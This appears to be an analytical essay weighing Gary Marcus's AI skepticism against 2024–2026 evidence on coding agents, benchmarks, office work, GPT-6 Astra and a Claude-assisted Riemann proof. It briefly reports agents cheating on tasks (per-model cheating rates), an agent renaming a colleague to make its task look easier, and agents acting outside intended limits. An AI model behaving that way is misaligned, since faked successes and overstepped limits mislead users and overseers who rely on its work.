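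Whole software projects are perhaps better evidence than any horizon. In O'Connell's *MirrorCode* (2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, AI rebuilds entire programs without seeing the original source code. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. Moving its roughly 535,000 lines of code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A project of that size must involve thousands of steps. With 95% or even 99% reliability per step, an agent that never corrected a mistake would have no realistic chance of finishing. So Claude, the tests or the engineer must have corrected nearly all the mistakes.

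Both examples, however, are copies of working programs, so anyone could check the new version against the old. Software that people keep changing is harder, because code that passes its tests can still be difficult to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had coding agents change the same program repeatedly and found that quality problems accumulated, including wordier code and worsening structure. Marcus had raised this worry in the "dud" post, where he quoted the MIT computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama comparing AI to a new credit card for "technical debt", the extra work that careless code creates later.

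### Consistency and office work

Marcus's test is whether a system gets things right consistently, and even very capable coding agents can fall short of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency with 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

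That drop is about what chance alone would produce. Four independent answers, each with a 96% to 98% chance of being right, will all be right 85% to 92% of the time. The same five models also got at least one right answer in every family when given four tries, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently. A user might fix many of these mistakes by asking several times and taking the most common answer, which is another form of error correction. This helps less if a model keeps misreading an image in the same way, and images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

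The exam also tends to make models look bad, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model in their trial group had already got wrong. It tests single answers, so it doesn't directly measure how reliably agents work. Still, the result is awkward for the companies, because their best models could not reliably count mugs in late 2026.

An agent can also be unreliable because it cheats, appearing to complete a task while breaking the rules. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This spread suggests that frequent cheating is not inherent to LLMs, which counts against Marcus's view that they can never be the basis for reliable agents. But even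 at the lowest rate, a business that ran 1,000 tasks a day would get about eight cheats, and each would look like a success until somebody checked.

The evidence on ordinary office work is thinner and older. DualEntry's *AI Still Fails One-Third of Real Accounting Tasks* reports a test of 19 models on 101 accounting tasks, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 66.0%, and GPT-4 scored 19.8%. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the best score today may well be higher. Public Accountant describes a similar test by the start-up Digits, in which no general-purpose model correctly classified more than 70% of 17,792 real transactions. Both companies sell accounting software, so they have a commercial reason to show that a general chatbot isn't enough. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who have no such product to sell, also found in *Finch* that agents had difficulty with finance and accounting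 work from real companies.

Yet businesses can gain from systems that fail a third of the time if a person checks the work. Public Accountant cites a Stanford–MIT study of accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools. They closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to talking with clients and checking quality, and kept more detailed ledgers, with no loss of quality. Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated its own gain from Claude at 20% of working time, or 213,000 hours, though the estimate appeared in connection with a product launch.

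In these cases the accountant or analyst supplies most of the error correction. Marcus's premise that useful agents must be reliable is therefore true of agents that work alone, but not of those with a competent supervisor. Even with a supervisor, an agent saves no time if checking its ledger takes as long as writing one.

### From "dud" to recall

On 10 October 2026, after a series of incidents in which agents from leading AI companies had acted outside their intended limits, Marcus urged the Trump administration to impose a temporary recall of the agents until the companies could fix them. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) compared the agents to "a car with defective brakes" and dismissed the administration's request for more disclosure as "anemic".

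About fourteen months earlier, Marcus had described AI agents as something nobody should trust with a calendar. Readers may wonder how the same products could be too unreliable to be useful and also capable enough to be dangerous.

The two claims are compatible because an agent that fails too often to be useful can still be dangerous if it succeeds even once. No professional would rely on an agent that broke into a certain kind of computer system once in 200 attempts, but over 10,000 attempts it would get in about 50 times. Marcus had already made this point about attacks on agents in 2025, when he wrote that "even one successful attack can be devastating".

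Reliability also includes staying within limits that the user would take for granted. The agent in TheAgentCompany that renamed a colleague had found a way to make its task look easier, which nobody would have wanted. This did no harm in a simulated office, but a more skilful agent with the same habit and a live internet connection could do a great deal of harm, so greater capability makes this sort of unreliability worse.

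Marcus's explanation fits less well. Getting into a defended computer system usually takes many correct steps in a row, and in 2025 he argued that an LLM's errors would eventually make it fail over such a sequence. If agents now complete enough of these sequences to justify a recall, they must be correcting their errors more often than he expected, at least in computing. That is hard to reconcile with calling them a dud, though he can still consistently call them unreliable.

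The recall would cover only open-ended agents with internet access, so it would still allow the narrow uses he has always accepted. But it would presumably include many coding agents, since programmers let them run commands and fetch what they need from the internet. If agents were still mostly a dud, little would be lost by withdrawing them. After projects like the Bun rewrite, a recall would mean giving up useful work, and Marcus does not weigh that loss against the danger in his post.

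## Whether the big announcements of 2024 to 2026 point to AGI

Marcus asks much the same questions about big AI announcements: who outside the company could test the system, whether it succeeds on tasks where no program can check the answer, and how much of the work people did. He asked them about OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with Claude. When he wrote about Anthropic's Claude Code, he mostly claimed vindication instead.

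### o3

OpenAI revealed o3 in a 25-minute live demo on 20 December 2024. Its most discussed result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet that require working out a rule from a few examples. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Some enthusiasts decided that AGI had arrived or was close.

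Marcus replied the next day, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results "truly impressive", but objected that OpenAI had chosen what to show and that no outsider except, arguably, Chollet's team had tested the model. Nearly everything in the demo was mathematics, coding or puzzles. His follow-up, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, added that OpenAI had trained o3 on what he believed were hundreds of public ARC examples, whereas a person needs only a few. Nobody had tested a version without that training, and Chollet agreed that somebody should have.

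Marcus's objection about training is his best one, because he named an experiment that could have proved him wrong. He was also right that o3 wasn't AGI, as Chollet himself had said. Chollet expected o3 to score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test, where a smart person would score over 95%. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). But the 2026 winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), so pointing to the next unsolved test worked as a reply for about two years.

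Marcus's other two objections were weaker. He cited an estimate that o3 cost about 1,000 times as much as paying people online to do the puzzles. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Altman says they do, that gap would close in three years. Marcus also argued that OpenAI would have called o3 GPT-5 if it were robust across most problems, so the name was "a strong hint" of limited scope. Eight months later he had to withdraw the assumption behind that argument.

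### GPT-5

At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, Altman said that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student and GPT-4o perhaps like a college student, while GPT-5 was like "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". Marcus wrote the same day, in *GPT-5 hot take*, that the model showed good progress on many fronts but was not a giant leap and was "obviously not AGI". He was much harsher two days later in *GPT-5*, where he reported that the model still broke the rules of chess and had trouble interpreting images, and that 3,000 users had successfully petitioned to get an older model back. He also admitted that he had been badly wrong to believe OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something remarkable.

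Few people now defend the launch of GPT-5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is usually more impressed by new models than Marcus is, agreed in *GPT-5* that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the launch, and that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he counted at least three distinct models in the release, judged at least two of them the best in their class, and thought people were overreacting to a bad rollout.

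Marcus drew a much larger conclusion, that the whole approach had hit a wall. One of his reasons was that GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before. That is good evidence that OpenAI had lost its lead, but it says little about how far the field had come since GPT-4, because Grok 4 had come just as far. (On the ten-ability scheme that Marcus co-signed that autumn, GPT-5 scored about twice as much as GPT-4.)

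His other reason was a study from Arizona State University, which called the written-out reasoning of LLMs "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training data. Marcus thought this was the same weakness he had found in small networks in 1998. His claim could be tested on later models. If the weakness is permanent, LLMs should keep failing in settings with unfamiliar rules.

### Claude Code

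By April 2026, Marcus was arguing in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code deserved that description. He based this on its leaked source code. At the centre he found a 3,167-line file that consists largely of one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He wrote that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it instantly, and that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

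The code Marcus describes is part of a harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Hundreds of IF-THEN branches are normal in software, including payroll programs. If wrapping an LLM in rules makes the result neurosymbolic, then nearly every product built on an LLM has been neurosymbolic from the start. A reader pointed out under the post that OpenAI was already screening GPT-3's output by simple string matching. The agents that Marcus called a dud in 2025 also ran inside conventional code, so the label can't explain the difference between them and the breakthrough.

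A stronger version of his argument is that a coding agent runs programs, reads error messages and tries again, none of which an LLM could do without tools. Marcus had said for years that a bigger model alone would not do a programmer's job, and he was right. But "isn't better because of scaling" is a causal claim, and the leaked file can't support it. To know what the harness contributes, somebody would have to run it with a weaker model and measure how much performance drops.

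Claude Code is also only part of what Marcus had asked for. In the GPT-5 post he wanted neurosymbolic AI "with explicit world models", able to reason about lasting representations of things. The branching code he describes decides what the program does next, which is much less ambitious. He acknowledges that only the first of the four steps he laid out in a 2020 article has happened.

### GPT-6 Astra

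OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in its largest training run ever, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). At the launch in September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes his more careful wording, that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

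Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, gives the most charitable reading of Brockman's statement, as a historical claim that people will look back on about this time as the beginning. The first smartphone lacked most features of today's phones, but it still began the smartphone era. On this reading, Astra's remaining failures don't refute Brockman, but no other evidence available in 2026 could refute him either. Bauschard's own verdict is only "proto-AGI".

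Jensen Huang was blunter. "AGI has arrived", he wrote on X three days later, in a post that Duprey (2026) covers in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*. It was his second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) recalls that in March he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. He has also called AGI a senseless milestone, since AI has already reached it for certain tasks and already earns money. His best argument is this last one, that AI now does work people pay for. But AGI "for certain tasks" drops the G, and Huang sells the chips. (That is a reason to check his claim, not a reason to think it false.)

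The best evidence for both men is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The foundation then reviewed 160 replays from two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" as a common failure, which is close to what Marcus had long said about LLMs.

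Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run ($18,817 against $26,098). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares it with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

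This would be hard to explain if AI systems could never handle unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. Those limits also matter for OpenAI's own definition of AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, the company's test of economically valuable work.

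Marcus's reply on launch day was tentative and fairly generous. He accepted that Astra was probably a real advance, but called its robustness "THE key question" and predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. The uneven results on office work and simple images since then are consistent with that prediction, though "loads" is too vague to test precisely.

He also complained that enthusiasts had got an early look and sceptics had not. This is a reasonable worry in general, but ARC Prize also had early access, and it published the lower score and the warning about AGI on launch day. Misleading numbers spread anyway. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) shows that a popular comparison of Astra (99.9%) with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%) used the adapter for Astra's score and the standard harness for Sol's.

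### Whether Astra vindicates neurosymbolic AI

Marcus was most pleased with how Astra played. It kept notes in its own compact code, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and wrote each game's rules in a similar shorthand. In a separate setup that let it run programs, it built small software tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating".

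He has a much better case here than with Claude Code, since these are explicit models of a world. But a neural network, not an engineer, wrote Astra's notation, after the largest training run in OpenAI's history. ARC Prize had seen similar but less precise notes from other models, so this looks more like gradual improvement than a new design.

Marcus has long held that general intelligence needs symbols and rules, and Astra's notes support that claim. He has also held that training LLMs further would not supply what was missing. If a network can learn to write down the rules of a game it has never seen, and then use them, that counts against the second claim. Someone who believes in scaling could fairly be as pleased with Astra as Marcus was. Marcus could reply that OpenAI has said little about how Astra works, so it may contain symbolic parts unknown to outsiders.

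People have read the ARC competitions as evidence both for and against Marcus's view. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* suggested calling the 2024 results "the bitter lesson of ARC", after Rich Sutton's essay arguing that data and computation beat built-in structure. A year later, Chollet and colleagues named the "refinement loop" as the theme of 2025. In this approach, which sounds closer to Marcus's view, a system repeatedly improves a program for each puzzle.

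An experiment could do better than this. The simplest would run weaker and stronger models in the same harness, and then the same models in a different one. ARC Prize's scores already fill three of the four cells:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No score in ARC Prize's write-up |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model in the standard harness adds about 55 points, and changing the harness around Astra adds about 37. Marcus is right that the surrounding software can make a large difference. But this adapter is a poor example of symbolic AI, because it contains no rules about the games and mostly keeps the network's earlier reasoning available to it.

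Running Sol with the adapter would fill the empty cell and show whether the harness or the model accounts for most of the headline score. A jump to 90% would point to the harness, and a score still near 10% would point to the model. Neither result would show whether size made Astra better, because OpenAI also changed its training methods, using other models to help supervise the training. To isolate the effect of scale, a company would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe and see when the shorthand appears. To find out whether the symbols help, ARC Prize could make Astra keep its notes in ordinary prose and see how far the score drops.

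Marcus proposes no such test in either post and doesn't say what result would count against him. In December 2024 he complained that people claiming AGI would craft their definitions after the fact, and wished they would draw "lines in the sand in advance". By the same standard, he should say in advance what counts as "neurosymbolic".

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from a known smooth estimate by much more than $\sqrt{x}$. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it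 as millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community confirmed the statement and the proof the next day.

Hardly anyone had expected this. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters on Metaculus had put the date in the 2040s as recently as July, and at 2035 a week earlier.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it had nothing to do with AGI. He argued that if AGI had arrived, "you wouldn't have needed the human mathematician to guide the whole process". As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done it alone.

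Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, gives a more mixed picture, in which Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest work. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two quite different arguments from a simpler "toy" problem and guided the work to the right analogous setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with a step that he thinks will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also describes the ideas in the toy problem as new, which casts doubt on Marcus's remark that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques.

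It is still unknown how much the guidance mattered, since nobody has published an attempt without it. A fair test would give Claude the same problem and resources but pair it with a less gifted mathematician, or cut off Alpöge's hints after a certain date. Those resources may have been enormous, but Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing he used.

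Even if Claude couldn't have managed without his guidance, it wouldn't follow that Claude falls short of AGI in Marcus's sense, which requires intelligence comparable to a human's. No human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in more than 160 years, and nearly everyone alive would have needed far more help than Claude did. An AI that could prove it alone would be well beyond human level, which is more than Marcus's definition requires.

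Marcus's second argument is stronger. Claude had Lean to catch its mistakes, and it had mathlib, a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that people had spent years writing. Biology and business have nothing like this. He says he predicted in 2024 that AI which can verify its answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far it has. (Amodei conceded something similar in January 2025, so the prediction doesn't do much to separate the two sides.)

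Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that led to little outside chess. The comparison fits Lean and mathlib, which are specialised for mathematics, but it fits Claude poorly, because Deep Blue could only play chess and programmers also use Claude to rewrite software.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accepts something like Marcus's limit but draws the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If he is right, AI that is good only at checkable tasks could help overcome that limit.

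That depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. A program can score a new training method, but the choice of which method to try is harder to grade. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.
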